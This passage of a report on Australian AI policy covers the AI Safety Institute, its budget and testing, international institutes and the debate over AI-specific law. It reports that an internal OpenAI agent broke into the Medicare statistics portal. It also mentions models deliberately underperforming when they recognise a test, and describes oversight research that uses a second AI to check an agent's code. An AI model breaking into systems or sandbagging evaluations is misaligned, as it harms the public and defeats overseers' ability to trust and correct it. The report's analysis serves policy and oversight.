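| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, launched in November 2023 under another name |
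| United States | AI Safety Institute, announced in November 2023 |
| European Union | AI Office, launched in early 2024 |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, launched in February 2024 |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, designated in May 2024 |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute, launched in November 2024 |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, launched in November 2024 |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, announced in January 2025 |
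| Germany | No dedicated institute |
| Italy | No dedicated institute |
| Australia | No dedicated institute |

Germany took longer than Australia to set up an institute. It formally decided to establish one only on 8 June 2026, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). The institute started work at the end of August, Rhein-Zeitung reported in *Neues Institut legt los* (2026).

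The best defence of the claim is that the EU had also signed, and its AI Office could serve as the institute for Germany and Italy. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the office as a regulator with a much stronger mandate than the early institutes, but one that also evaluates general-purpose models and represents the EU at meetings of institutes. However, France built its own institute despite being in the EU. In Germany, the digital industry association Bitkom (2026) made an argument very similar to the Australian one, writing that the government had pledged support for such institutes at Seoul and now planned to honour the pledge.

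The claim also fails under a looser test. If a research programme or another relevant institution is enough, as the declaration allows, Australia could have pointed to CSIRO and had arguably not broken its commitment. Advocates could accurately have said that eight of the 11 signatories had an institute or something close to one and Australia did not, which would have been almost as embarrassing for the government and much harder to rebut.

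Ministers did not try to rebut the argument that Australia had defaulted on its Seoul commitment. When they announced the AISI in November 2025, Charlton said that Australia had committed at Seoul to establish an institute and was now delivering on that commitment. Ayres also traced the institute to Seoul in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute* (2025). These statements do not change what the leaders signed in 2024, but they gave the argument credibility after the fact, because a government that says it made a promise can't easily deny it later. They are weaker evidence that Seoul caused the decision, since ministers announcing new spending have an obvious reason to present it as a promise kept.

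Advocates also could not use the argument to demand more once the institute existed, and it gave little support to the campaign's other request, an AI Act. The ministerial statement suited that request better. In it, governments recognised their role in establishing "frameworks for managing risks" from frontier AI, and hoped to develop proposals before the Paris summit on the level at which those risks become severe. Australian advocates appear to have made little use of either passage. The government could have replied to the first that existing law was its framework, but the second had a target date, and the Paris summit ended without agreed thresholds.

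### The international network of institutes

The network that the leaders had hoped for began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Australia could join a year before it announced an institute because the founders also admitted government offices that work on AI safety. The network's mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) set out four priorities: research, testing, guidance, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Each is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member has to share anything it would rather withhold.

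In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explained the change as a new focus on the science of evaluation. The new name also dropped the word "safety", as some members had already done at home. Tech Policy Press reports that the Trump administration had renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and given more weight to national security. Australia had announced an institute with "safety" in its name only two weeks before the UK government published the network's new name.

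For a small member, the main benefit is probably help with test methods. For example, one institute might give a model one attempt at each of 100 hacking tasks, and the model completes 20. Another might allow ten attempts and better software tools, and the same model completes 60. Unless both institutes record their settings, a minister could receive contradictory reports about the same model. In July 2026 the network finished its first guidance on such problems, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose tests, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep logs.

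Members also publish their own advice, such as the French institute's guidance for evaluators with little time, computing power or expertise. The institute recommends first asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then running simple tests to see whether a longer study is worthwhile. This is sensible advice for a new institute like Australia's, which cannot test every model.

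Membership does not guarantee access to the most sensitive material. The Canadian institute argued for as much transparency as possible, but would withhold data from tests on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because publishing that data could help attackers or let developers train models on the answers. Institutes can exchange it privately if they trust each other. A small member therefore depends on good relations with the British and American institutes for access to the tests that matter most to catastrophic-risk advocates.

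### Whether a middle power can shape AI governance

The argument about Seoul rests on a larger claim that a middle power, a country with some diplomatic weight but far less than the United States or China, can influence how the world governs AI. Albanese has increasingly acted on this idea. In September 2026 he and the leaders of Canada, Finland, Norway, Singapore and the European Commission signed a statement that AI must remain under human control, according to Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* (2026). He also called on the United States and China to agree to a pact similar to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. President Trump had recently rejected a cautious approach, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", and the statement had no obvious effect on his government, which the signatories most needed to persuade.

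The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published that month, makes the more practical suggestion that Australia develop ways to verify whether countries are complying with an AI agreement. If the United States and China agreed to limit the computing power anyone could use to train a model, each would be tempted to cheat if it thought the other was cheating. Australia's lack of frontier AI developers is an advantage in verification, because a country with its own developers might go easy on them during inspections or use the inspections to spy on rivals.

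The article cites Australia's role in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty as a precedent. In 1996 the negotiations required consensus, which let a single country block the text, so Australia took the draft directly to the United Nations General Assembly. It now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third-highest number of any country. A middle power can help advance a treaty, but its influence has limits. The test ban has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China signed it without ratifying it. The monitoring system works anyway and detected North Korea's nuclear tests.

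AI training would be harder to monitor from a distance than nuclear testing. A station in central Australia can pick up the waves from a nuclear explosion overseas, but it can't detect a training run in Texas or Inner Mongolia. Inspectors would need access to foreign data centres or reliable equipment inside them, so Australia's large territory would help little.

Australia could still be a good place to develop the equipment. It has 160 data centres and another 90 in development. One method under study is monitoring electricity use. Training tends to keep thousands of chips working together for long periods, while a chatbot's power use rises and falls with user demand. Early results suggest that these patterns can help distinguish training from other computing. Researchers could test the method in working Australian data centres, then ask another team to disguise a training run and check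 whether the monitoring detects it. A successful disguise would also be useful, because it would show negotiators what they could not yet verify under an agreement.

Australia's lack of frontier developers is also the main objection to the plan. It removes a conflict of interest, but it means few Australians have trained a frontier model or know how someone might hide one. In the Lowy Institute's *Australia's AI edge is staying ready, not leading the race*, Vikas Kumar argues that Australia is unlikely to compete in frontier models and should aim to stay connected enough to respond as they change. This is compatible with verification research, though it suggests a smaller role than leadership. Australia would have to recruit from overseas developers or work closely with them, which would weaken the independence that made it attractive as a verifier.

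Australia's alliances are another difficulty, and *AI needs trust* concedes that China is unlikely to regard an American ally as neutral. In November 2026 Australia joined a US-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains (IANS, *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech*, 2026), which will not have helped. A multilateral body with inspectors from several countries would reduce the problem. At home, the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office has experience with nuclear and chemical treaties, and the AISI has contacts among AI developers, but neither has a mandate to verify AI agreements. *AI needs trust* asks the government to fund a research programme that both would help to design. This is a modest and affordable first step, and an Australian regulator could use the tools even if Washington and Beijing never reach an agreement.

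### New Zealand's signatures

New Zealand was not represented at Bletchley, according to RNZ's *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023), and joined the declaration nearly a year later. At Seoul it signed the ministerial statement but not the leaders' declaration or the statement of intent, and it does not belong to the network of institutes. The Prime Minister of Canada's list of signatories to the Paris statement also includes New Zealand.

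Judith Collins, then the technology minister, said that the Bletchley and Seoul texts reinforced the government's focus on responsible use of AI. In the New Zealand Government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, she said she expected important safety standards and pressure to come from "the international stage". She promised a national strategy to encourage the use of AI but did not mention an institute.

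No prominent New Zealand group appears to have accused the government of breaking a summit commitment. That accusation would be harder to make than in Australia, because New Zealand never signed the passage about creating institutes. Its ministers did sign the passage about managing the risks of frontier AI within their own jurisdictions, so advocates could reasonably ask which New Zealand agency manages those risks and whether it has anyone who can test a model.

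## The Australian AI Safety Institute

The Australian AI Safety Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models, advises government and publishes research. It cannot license or fine the companies that build these models, or decide whether they may release them. By December 2026 it was testing frontier models on a far smaller budget than its British counterpart had.

### What the institute can and cannot do

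Repeated testing can show how fast AI is changing. The UK AI Security Institute gives successive models tasks in areas such as cyber security and software engineering. According to the blog hey.paris, the institute found that the success rate on cyber security tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. A health minister who saw those figures might replace old hospital computers sooner, but the institute could not order a hospital to do so.

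The Australian institute has four teams, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of briefs to ministers that became public under freedom of information law:

- Emerging AI Risks tracks new developments in AI and the harm it is already doing.
- Technical AI Safety Evaluation tests advanced systems and does research.
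- AI Risk Advisory advises agencies and regulators, and works with outside experts and the intelligence agencies.
- AI Regulatory Engagement handles requests from the rest of the public service and follows up what regulators have done.

If the testers found that a new model could help an amateur break into hospital software, the evaluation team would write up the result, and the advisory team would tell the health department how to reduce the risk. The engagement team would later check whether the department had done so. The National AI Centre would turn the advice into guidance for private hospitals, because the AISI does not run a public advice service. If the department did nothing, the AISI's only remedy would be to tell ministers.

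Officials told Charlton in February 2026 that the institute was "not a compliance or enforcement body" and had no statutory powers. But in the public announcement, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton (2025) had promised that it would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", and unions welcomed it partly for that reason. The institute's test results could help a regulator prove that a company had broken the law, but only the regulator could act on them.

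### The campaign of 2025

Good Ancestors asked for an institute in a pre-budget submission in January 2025. It argued on economic grounds, as Sadler later did with the new ministers, but the surveys only weakly support the idea that safety measures would make people use AI more.

A simpler economic argument is that the institute is a form of insurance. It costs about $7.5 million a year, so it would pay for itself by preventing one $20 million incident (the threshold for moderate harm in Good Ancestors' expert survey) every two years and eight months. That seems achievable, but only if a regulator or developer acts on the institute's advice.

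In March, hundreds of AI experts, public figures and other citizens called on the government to create an institute and adopt guardrails for high-risk AI. The campaigners then published a scorecard of candidates' positions for the May federal election. A scorecard makes it harder for candidates to avoid a subject, but they could still support an institute without specifying its size or powers.

The Business Council, unions and human rights advocates also supported an institute, for different reasons. They probably agreed partly because a body that could only test and advise would give researchers a partner in government and unions a source of evidence, without imposing new duties on companies. The campaign's other main request, an AI Act, would have imposed such duties, and the government rejected it a week after announcing the institute.

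### The announcement and the reactions

At a press conference on 25 November 2025, a journalist asked Ayres what the institute would cost. He replied only that the government would fund it "to do its job properly", according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. In December, almost halfway through the 2025–26 financial year, the budget update provided $29.8 million for that year and the next three, and $7.9 million a year after that.

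The money went partly to expanding existing work. When ministers made the announcement, the industry department, which houses the institute, already had staff monitoring AI risks and dealing with foreign institutes. It still had to hire technical specialists and buy the computer systems they would need for testing.

Alex Hawke, the Opposition's spokesman on industry, said the announcement did not make up for Labor's "dithering", Information Age reported. He accused the government of sending mixed messages, since Husic was still publicly calling for an AI Act, and warned that unions might use AI as a pretext for interfering in industry. But Hawke also wanted Australians protected from AI's risks and did not attack the idea of an institute, so a change of government would not necessarily end it.

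Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions called the institute an important first step. Toby Walsh of UNSW, who had said Australia "desperately" needed one, responded with "Bravo!" Other researchers were pleased but more cautious. Saeri said the institute would need enough money for computing as well as staff, and a mission statement centred on frontier risks. Noetel wanted a leader with credibility in Silicon Valley, who could persuade AI companies to give the institute access to their models.

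### How the budget compares

Weatherall compared the AISI's funding with that of three foreign institutes. The British figure comes from the UK government's 2025 spending review, which set budgets for three years of day-to-day spending and four years of investment. The yearly amount therefore depends on which period applies. All figures in the table are in Australian dollars.

| Institute | Funding | Average per year | Per resident per year |
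|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | About $460 million | $115–153 million | $1.65–2.20 |
| Singapore | About $11 million a year | $11 million | $1.80 |
| Canada | About $50 million over five years | $10 million | $0.24 |
| Australia | $29.8 million over four years | $7.5 million | $0.27 |

The British institute therefore has 15 to 21 times as much money each year as the Australian one. Per resident, the gap narrows to six to eight times, and Australia spends slightly more than Canada. Spending per resident is a reasonable measure of how much a country contributes, but a poor guide to what its institute can do, because testing a model costs the same in a country of 28 million people as in one of 69 million.

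Weatherall also pointed out that OpenAI spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025. At that rate, the company would spend the AISI's yearly budget in less than three hours. No public institute could match such spending, or needs to, since testing a model is much cheaper than developing one, but the comparison gives some idea of the salaries and computing power an institute has to compete with. Weatherall reported strong support at the AI Safety Forum for a significantly higher budget, although people who attend it are more likely than most to favour one.

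### The poll of 139 professionals

In late 2025 Good Ancestors polled 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy. It asked what they hoped the institute would do, what would attract people like them to work there, and what would put them off. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reports the main results:

- 58.2% wanted the institute to work on both catastrophic frontier risks and broader harms such as bias and loss of privacy.
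- 30.6% wanted it to concentrate on catastrophic risks.
- 11.2% wanted it to concentrate on broader harms.
- 67.9% said strong international connections would help attract them or people like them.
- 90% said an overly bureaucratic culture would be a deal breaker.
- More than half said the same of a budget below $10 million a year.

The first three percentages fit 134 answers (78, 41 and 15 people), so a few respondents probably skipped that question.

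The sample over-represents supporters of the institute. Good Ancestors had campaigned for it, and people who specialise in AI safety already think the subject deserves public money. Some may also have hoped to work there. The poll is therefore weak evidence that Australia needs an institute or should give it a larger budget. It is better evidence about recruitment, because the respondents are the people an institute would want to hire.

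Even on recruitment, people may be more flexible about a real job than their answers about a hypothetical one suggest. The government gave the institute about $7.5 million a year, which is below the level that more than half called unacceptable. Yet according to Charlton, by July 2026 its staff included people who had worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind.

### Frontier risks or all AI harms

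Noetel argued that the institute should concentrate on frontier AI because other parts of government already dealt with current risks. The privacy regulator can investigate a company that misuses personal data, for instance, but nobody else had the job of finding out whether a new model could help someone build a weapon. A small body also tends to do better work with a narrow focus.

The argument for a broader remit is that the same skills apply to both kinds of harm. Someone who can test whether a model resists requests about pathogens can also test whether it gives dangerous advice to a distressed teenager. Sector regulators may have the legal power to deal with that harm but no one who can test the model. The public is also more likely to support an institute whose work affects them now.

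The government chose the broader remit. The Australian AI Safety Institute's *About us* page describes a focus on advanced and frontier models, but also includes monitoring how AI affects families and communities. Mondaq's *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* summarises the British institute's functions more narrowly, as technical evaluation, basic research and the exchange of information. Australia has given a much smaller institute at least as much to do. The institute could manage both frontier models and current harms if regulators brought it specific technical questions about those harms and did most of the other work on them themselves.

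### A branch of the industry department

The AISI is a branch of the department's Technology and Digital Policy Division, so its head reports through the same officials who advise ministers on AI policy. Because it is part of the department, the government did not need to pass a law to set it up, and the institute could use the department's existing security clearances, offices and contacts.

It also exposes the institute to political pressure. Its minister is responsible for attracting AI investment as well as for AI safety, and might not welcome evidence that a major investor's model is dangerous. Part of the institute's job is to advise where the law needs updating, yet it began work under a government that had just decided to rely on existing law. A later minister could also close or merge the branch without asking parliament.

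An independent statutory office, which the Human Rights Commission had wanted, would give the head more protection and could have a legal duty to publish its findings. Setting one up would take longer, and the office might have less influence on daily government decisions. A useful compromise would be to keep the branch but require it to publish its test results, except for details that would help attackers, after a fixed delay. Ministers would see the results first but could not suppress them.

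The newsletter article *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI* criticised the institute for being part of government, with no real powers and a fairly modest budget. Making the institute independent would address only the first complaint, because it would still need the legal power to demand access to a model, and the money to test it properly.

### Public service pay or specialist pay

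AISI staff are ordinary public servants. The department told ministers it would hire them through its usual procedures, including its rules on security and conflicts of interest. It graded the head's job at Band 1, the lowest of the three levels in the Senior Executive Service. That is the normal grade for a branch head, but an AI company can pay an experienced researcher far more.

The advertisement for the Head of AI Safety Research and Testing called for someone who had led experimental research on frontier systems and designed safety tests for them. Few people have done both, and most of those who have could work for an AI developer instead.

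Higher pay would help, but it would mean fewer staff. If each employee costs $200,000 a year including overheads, the budget pays for 37 people, or 18 if each costs $400,000. Other public servants might resent the difference in pay. The AISI has partly avoided the problem by commissioning the Gradient Institute and working with CSIRO, whose researchers do not need to join the department. That is sensible for research projects, but less suitable for tests that involve secret material or a developer's unreleased model.

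### Leadership and staff

Kate Conroy started as head of the institute in May 2026, according to ABC News (2026). The department gave her title as general manager of AI governance and said her team was still working to establish the institute. Conroy had co-written a national framework for the use of AI in government, according to Daily Nous.

Her policy experience suits an institute that spends much of its time advising other agencies. She lacks the Silicon Valley background that Noetel had recommended, which makes the technical staff more important. Professor Paul Salmon was due to join in July as research lead for safety science. He studies how people and technology interact in accidents, which is useful for investigating AI failures that involve a whole organisation.

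### Testing, partnerships and publications

Ayres had expected the institute to be running early in 2026, and the department planned to have its own frontier testing ready by 30 April. It seems to have taken slightly longer. In July, Charlton said that the AISI was testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month of operations. Dudley-Nicholson and Garbutt-Young, in *'Deceiving' AI tech to be expanded in Australia*, reported that testing and two research projects had started. Charlton did not name the models, and the AISI does not appear to have published any of its own test results, so outsiders cannot yet judge the quality of its testing.

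The institute relies on developers' cooperation for access to their models. It works with them under memorandums of understanding, which are usually statements of intent that neither side can enforce. Anthropic has signed one with the Australian government. A company that dislikes a test could decline to help with the next one, which gives the institute a reason to be tactful. The British institute has a similar problem despite its much larger budget. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers to obtain models as one of the gaps in the UK's approach.

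In May 2026, Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes to share testing methods, expertise and intelligence about AI risks. The agreements may be the AISI's most valuable gain so far, since they could give it access to sensitive tests that other institutes do not publish.

The CSIRO project on alignment studies how people can oversee AI systems that work faster than anyone can check. For example, an official might receive 10,000 lines of code from an AI agent and have an afternoon to approve it. A second AI system could search for errors and show the official only the doubtful parts, but it might miss the same errors as the first. CSIRO leads the project, with support from the AISI and British partners. Charlton expected results later in 2026, though none appear to be public yet.

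The institute's first publication, in August, was the Gradient Institute's report on how AI agents fail when they interact, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026). The AISI's website also refers to several joint tests with foreign institutes. At least one of these, on safety in different languages, is older than the AISI, since the Department of Industry, Science and Resources first published its account of the test in February 2025. By December 2026 the institute had produced little public work of its own, which is unsurprising because its head had been there for seven months.

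### The Medicare breach

The institute's first serious test was the breach of the Medicare statistics portal, which the institute learned about late. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the incident using emails the government gave to parliament. An OpenAI agent broke into the portal on 19 June. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for security tips from the public. Services Australia confirmed the weakness five days later. The AISI and the Prime Minister's office did not learn of the incident until nine days after the email.

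Better testing would probably not have prevented this incident. The agent was an internal OpenAI system without the safeguards usual in the company's public models, so the AISI could have missed it even by testing every model on sale in Australia. The institute depends on companies and other agencies to report such incidents, and in June 2026 nobody had clear instructions to notify it.

The AISI then helped with the government's rapid review, which the Prime Minister's department ran with the Office of AI and several security and service agencies. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One was to consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time, including cases where a system misbehaves without being told to. This would fix the institute's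 main difficulty in the Medicare case if the reports reached it promptly. The government did not release the review's findings, so the AISI's contribution is unclear.

### Whether it could assess every frontier model

Under the standards that Albanese announced in November 2026, AI companies will have to permit independent assessment of their models. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) reports that a new regulator will supervise the safeguards, but its list of the standards does not name an assessor. The AISI is the obvious candidate because the government created it to test models. A legal duty to permit assessment would end the AISI's dependence on companies' goodwill.

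The AISI does not have the resources to do this alone. Suppose five companies each release four frontier models a year, and the computing for each assessment costs $100,000. That would use $2 million of the $7.5 million budget. The rest would pay for about 27 people at $200,000 each, or about seven in each team. The seven people in the testing team would have just over two weeks for each model, with no time left for research or checking updates.

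In two weeks they could run tests that the British institute had already designed and compare the results with the developer's figures. They would be much less likely to discover a new danger, or to notice that a model was deliberately performing badly because it had recognised the test. Such an assessment would catch careless or exaggerated safety claims, but it should not be the only basis for deciding that a model is safe.

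The current budget is reasonable for an institute that advises government and contributes to tests abroad. To assess every frontier model, the AISI would need either several times as much money, perhaps from fees on developers, or permission to rely on assessments by approved outsiders and foreign institutes. It could also specialise. One respondent to Good Ancestors' poll suggested testing whether AI systems can help design dangerous organisms, because Australia has strong expertise in quarantine and agricultural diseases. Partners such as the UK would probably find this more useful than an Australian copy of their own tests.

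## The dispute over AI-specific law

The AISI can tell ministers that the law has a gap, but only parliament can fill it. From September 2024, Australians disagreed about how parliament should do so:

- Supporters of AI-specific law wanted anyone who develops or deploys a risky AI system to take set precautions before it can hurt people.
- Supporters of technology-neutral law wanted government to start from a particular harm, apply or amend the laws that already deal with it, and write rules for AI only if nothing else would work.

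Husic's department intended its mandatory guardrails to work alongside existing law. The Productivity Commission, the main advocate of technology-neutral law, accepted that some AI-specific rules might prove necessary. The dispute was therefore largely about whether AI-specific rules or existing law should come first.

### The ten mandatory guardrails

Husic released the guardrails proposal on 5 September 2024. People wanted "protections in place if things go off the rails", he said, according to ADM+S Centre's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI*. Under the proposal, set out in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI would have had to:

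1. publish an accountability process, with clear roles and a plan for complying with the law
2. identify and reduce risks
3. protect their systems, and check the quality and origin of their data
4. test models before release and monitor systems afterwards
5. make sure that people can oversee the system and intervene
6. tell people when AI makes decisions about them, interacts with them or generates content
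7. let affected people challenge the use of AI or its results
8. share information about data, models and systems with other organisations in the supply chain
9. keep records so that outsiders can check compliance
10. assess and certify their own compliance with the other guardrails.

A system could count as high-risk because of its known or foreseeable uses. An organisation would weigh how severe and widespread the possible harm might be to a person's human rights, health, safety or legal position, to groups of people, and to the economy, society, environment or rule of law. Software that decides whether applicants are suitable for a job would be high-risk, while software that fills in payroll forms from timesheets probably would not.

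The department put general-purpose models, defined as those that people can use or adapt for a variety of purposes, in a separate category because nobody can foresee all their uses. It proposed to apply the guardrails to all of them, but asked whether a technical threshold, such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ calculations during training, would work better. Developers would have had to deliberately try to draw out dangerous abilities in these models.

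The definitions attracted criticism. In its *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, the Reserve Bank of Australia asked for more clarity about both high-risk AI and general-purpose models. AIIA (2024) suggested a "whitelist" of exempt uses that serve the public good, such as cyber security. A blanket exemption for cyber security would be risky, since a system that finds weaknesses for a defender can also find them for an attacker.

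The department offered three ways to put the guardrails into law:

- Option 1 would add them to existing laws, one field at a time.
- Option 2 would define them in a new framework law and amend existing laws to match.
- Option 3 would create an AI Act covering the whole economy.

The consultation lasted only a month, and the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, *Taking responsibility*, 2024). The Law Council of Australia, in *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), called the proposals thoughtfully prepared and accepted that current law might not adequately remedy some harms from AI. *Mandatory Guardrails*, a commentary on the consultation, welcomed the department's acknowledgement that AI could cause catastrophic harm, for example through its use in weapons.

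### The Productivity Commission's procedure

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission published an interim report that called for a pause on the guardrails. The government was still considering an AI Act at the time, according to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*. The Commission's final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), welcomed the government's decision to drop the guardrails. It is dated 10 December, eight days after that decision, so only the interim report could have influenced the government's choice.

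The Commission recommended that government take these steps in order:

1. Identify how people use AI or soon will, and how much this adds to the risk of serious harm.
2. Check whether existing law covers the added risk, perhaps with better guidance or enforcement.
3. If it does not, amend the law or write a new technology-neutral one.
4. Write AI-specific rules only if the earlier steps are not feasible or would not reduce the risk enough.

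Australia's law on sexual deepfakes is the best example of a technology-neutral alternative to AI-specific law. Fake sexual images of real people were difficult and expensive to make until AI made them cheap. In 2024 the Australian parliament made it a crime to share sexual images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. The law applies equally to images made with AI, ordinary editing software or tools not yet invented.

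The Commission accepted that this approach has limits. Australia requires imported cars to meet design rules before anyone can drive them, because punishing manufacturers after a crash would not protect people well enough. The industry department had compared AI with gene and nuclear technology, which also have their own rules. Much of the dispute depends on whether AI is more like a car or more like photo-editing software, whose misuse the law can punish afterwards.

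The Commission thought the guardrails were good voluntary advice but objected to making them compulsory, because they would apply to every high-risk use, including those already covered by existing law. Medical devices, for instance, already have to meet similar requirements. It also objected that the guardrails could apply to everyday chatbots such as ChatGPT, and that they regulated processes such as testing and record-keeping instead of harmful outcomes.

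Duplication was a real problem, though parliament could have exempted products that already pass an equivalent test. The objection to regulating processes is less convincing, because a rule that applies only after harm has happened is too late if the harm is irreversible.

By the time of the final report, government bodies had completed reviews of consumer law, health care and medical devices. The reviews of consumer law and medical devices found that the definition of "manufacturer" might need amending for AI. The Commission wanted the remaining reviews completed urgently but set no deadline, so its condition for considering AI-specific rules could delay such rules indefinitely.

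The Human Technology Institute had suggested a quick, high-level gap analysis alongside work on the guardrails. The Commission replied that the guardrails proposed in 2024 had still been designed without the results. That is true of the original proposal, but officials could have changed a draft law as the results came in.

### Where the $116 billion comes from

The Commission and news reports both highlighted an estimate that AI could add about $116 billion to Australia's economy over ten years. The Commission reached this figure by changing two assumptions in a low estimate for the United States by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Both estimates concern multifactor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that produce it.

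| Step | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI would be profitable | 23% | 70% |
| Tasks for which people would use AI | 4.6% | 14% |
| Productivity gain in those tasks | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Productivity gain across the economy | 0.53% | 2.3% |

Acemoglu took the 23% from a study of computer vision at 2022 prices. The Productivity Commission expected computing to become cheaper, and companies to buy ready-made AI tools instead of always building their own. It assumed that half of the possible uses would need custom systems, and that 50% of those uses and 90% of the rest would be profitable, which averages to 70%.

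The Commission's second change was to assume that AI sometimes saves on capital as well as labour. Acemoglu drew on two studies in which AI saved 27% of labour, and lowered this to 21.5% because some tasks are harder than those in the studies. He then multiplied by labour's share of income, about 53%, to get 11.4%, because a factory that needs fewer workers still needs the same building and machines. The Commission assumed that AI would save on both half the time. For example, a company that needs fewer programmers also needs fewer laptops and less office space. This gives a saving of 16.4%, the average of 11.4% and 21.5%.

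Dividing the economy-wide gain of 2.3% by labour's share of income gives a 4.3% rise in labour productivity. Australia's annual output is about $2.7 trillion, and 4.3% of that is $116 billion, or $4,400 per person. The $116 billion is therefore how much larger annual output would be by the end of the decade, not a total for the ten years.

The $116 billion estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If using AI were profitable for 50% of exposed tasks instead of 70%, it would fall to about $83 billion. The studies the Commission reviewed put the productivity gain between 0.5% and 13%, and the lowest gain would be worth about $26 billion. The Commission called its estimate conservative, partly because most of the evidence on individual tasks came from earlier AI models, which were much less capable.

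None of this shows what guardrails would cost, and the Commission said it could not directly estimate the effects of changes to AI regulation. Its commissioner Stephen King nevertheless warned that economy-wide AI rules could make Australia "fall behind the curve", according to Cyber Daily's *Chalmers & Productivity Commission bullish on AI, but others not so sure*. To use the $116 billion as an argument against guardrails, he would have needed to show how much AI use they would prevent. Annual output would be about $8 billion lower if guardrails reduced the share of tasks from 14% to 13%, and about $8 billion higher if greater trust raised it to 15%.

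Unions also questioned who would benefit from growth. In its *Submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025), the media workers' union, MEAA, disputed the idea that higher productivity automatically raises wages. Workers whose pay does not rise would have less reason to accept weaker protection in return for growth.

### Whether existing law is enough

Industry opposed the guardrails partly on the grounds that existing law was enough, or at least that nobody had shown otherwise. The Tech Council of Australia, the Business Council and Amazon told the Productivity Commission that mandatory rules should wait for the gap analyses. DIGI, which represents online platforms, wanted government to give regulators the resources to find out how far existing laws covered AI. Westpac, one of Australia's largest banks, had pointed out in 2024 that many of the extensive rules for financial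 services would apply when a bank used AI.

Academics were much less confident in existing laws. In their submission on the guardrails, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024) agreed with the government that neither Australia's laws nor its ways of enforcing them were fit for purpose. ADM+S later told the Commission that AI systems and their supply chains were so complex and opaque that existing laws were extremely difficult to apply. The Fair Work Act already requires agreements between employers and staff to provide for consultation on major changes. Unions argued that this was inadequate for AI, but employer groups disagreed.

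Two cases show where existing law is sufficient and where it is not.

#### A discriminatory hiring tool

Suppose 500 men and 500 equally qualified women apply for jobs at a company, and its software shortlists 100 of the men but only 50 of the women. Discrimination law already applies, whether a manager or a computer makes the selection. But each rejected woman sees only her own rejection, so she would find it very hard to prove discrimination.

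The guardrails would have addressed this directly by requiring the developer to test the tool, the employer to tell applicants about it and let them challenge the result, and both to keep records. Testing can work, as when Amazon abandoned an AI recruiting tool that favoured men.

Parliament could achieve much the same with a technology-neutral amendment that required large employers to tell applicants about any automated or standardised screening and to record the results for men and women. This would also cover a biased old-fashioned personality test. Existing law is therefore not sufficient, but the Commission's procedure could fix it if someone carried it out. None of the three completed reviews was about discrimination in hiring.

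#### A dangerous model with no Australian deployer

An American developer could publish an open-weight model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Anyone in Australia could download the model, even if no Australian company offered it.

Making and releasing a pathogen to kill people is already a crime. Under the Commission's procedure, if AI makes an existing crime much more likely, government first considers stronger enforcement or heavier penalties. Neither is likely to deter someone prepared to commit mass murder, and neither affects the AI model. A technology-neutral rule such as compulsory screening of imported DNA would help, but only with one route to an attack.

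The Commission's last resort, AI-specific rules, also fits general-purpose models poorly. The Commission would allow such rules only for particular "use cases" that existing or technology-neutral law cannot handle, and it wanted the agency with expertise in each use to carry out the review. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and no single agency has expertise in all of them, so the claim that existing law is enough fails for these models.

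But the guardrails might have failed too. They would have required the developer to look for dangerous abilities, but the department was considering duties for people who develop and deploy AI in Australia, and had not decided how to enforce them. In this case nobody in Australia can be held responsible, and a developer with no business in the country could ignore its law. The case is a good argument for duties on developers backed by international agreement, which Good Ancestors had proposed in 2025, but a weaker one for the guardrails as the department wrote them.

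### Whether early rules deter investment

Industry groups also argued that early regulation discourages investment. The AIIA told the Commission that uncertainty about new laws was making companies "wait and see". It did not oppose all legislation, but said any new laws should cover only high-risk uses until AI's development was clearer. The department had proposed something similar for everything except general-purpose models.

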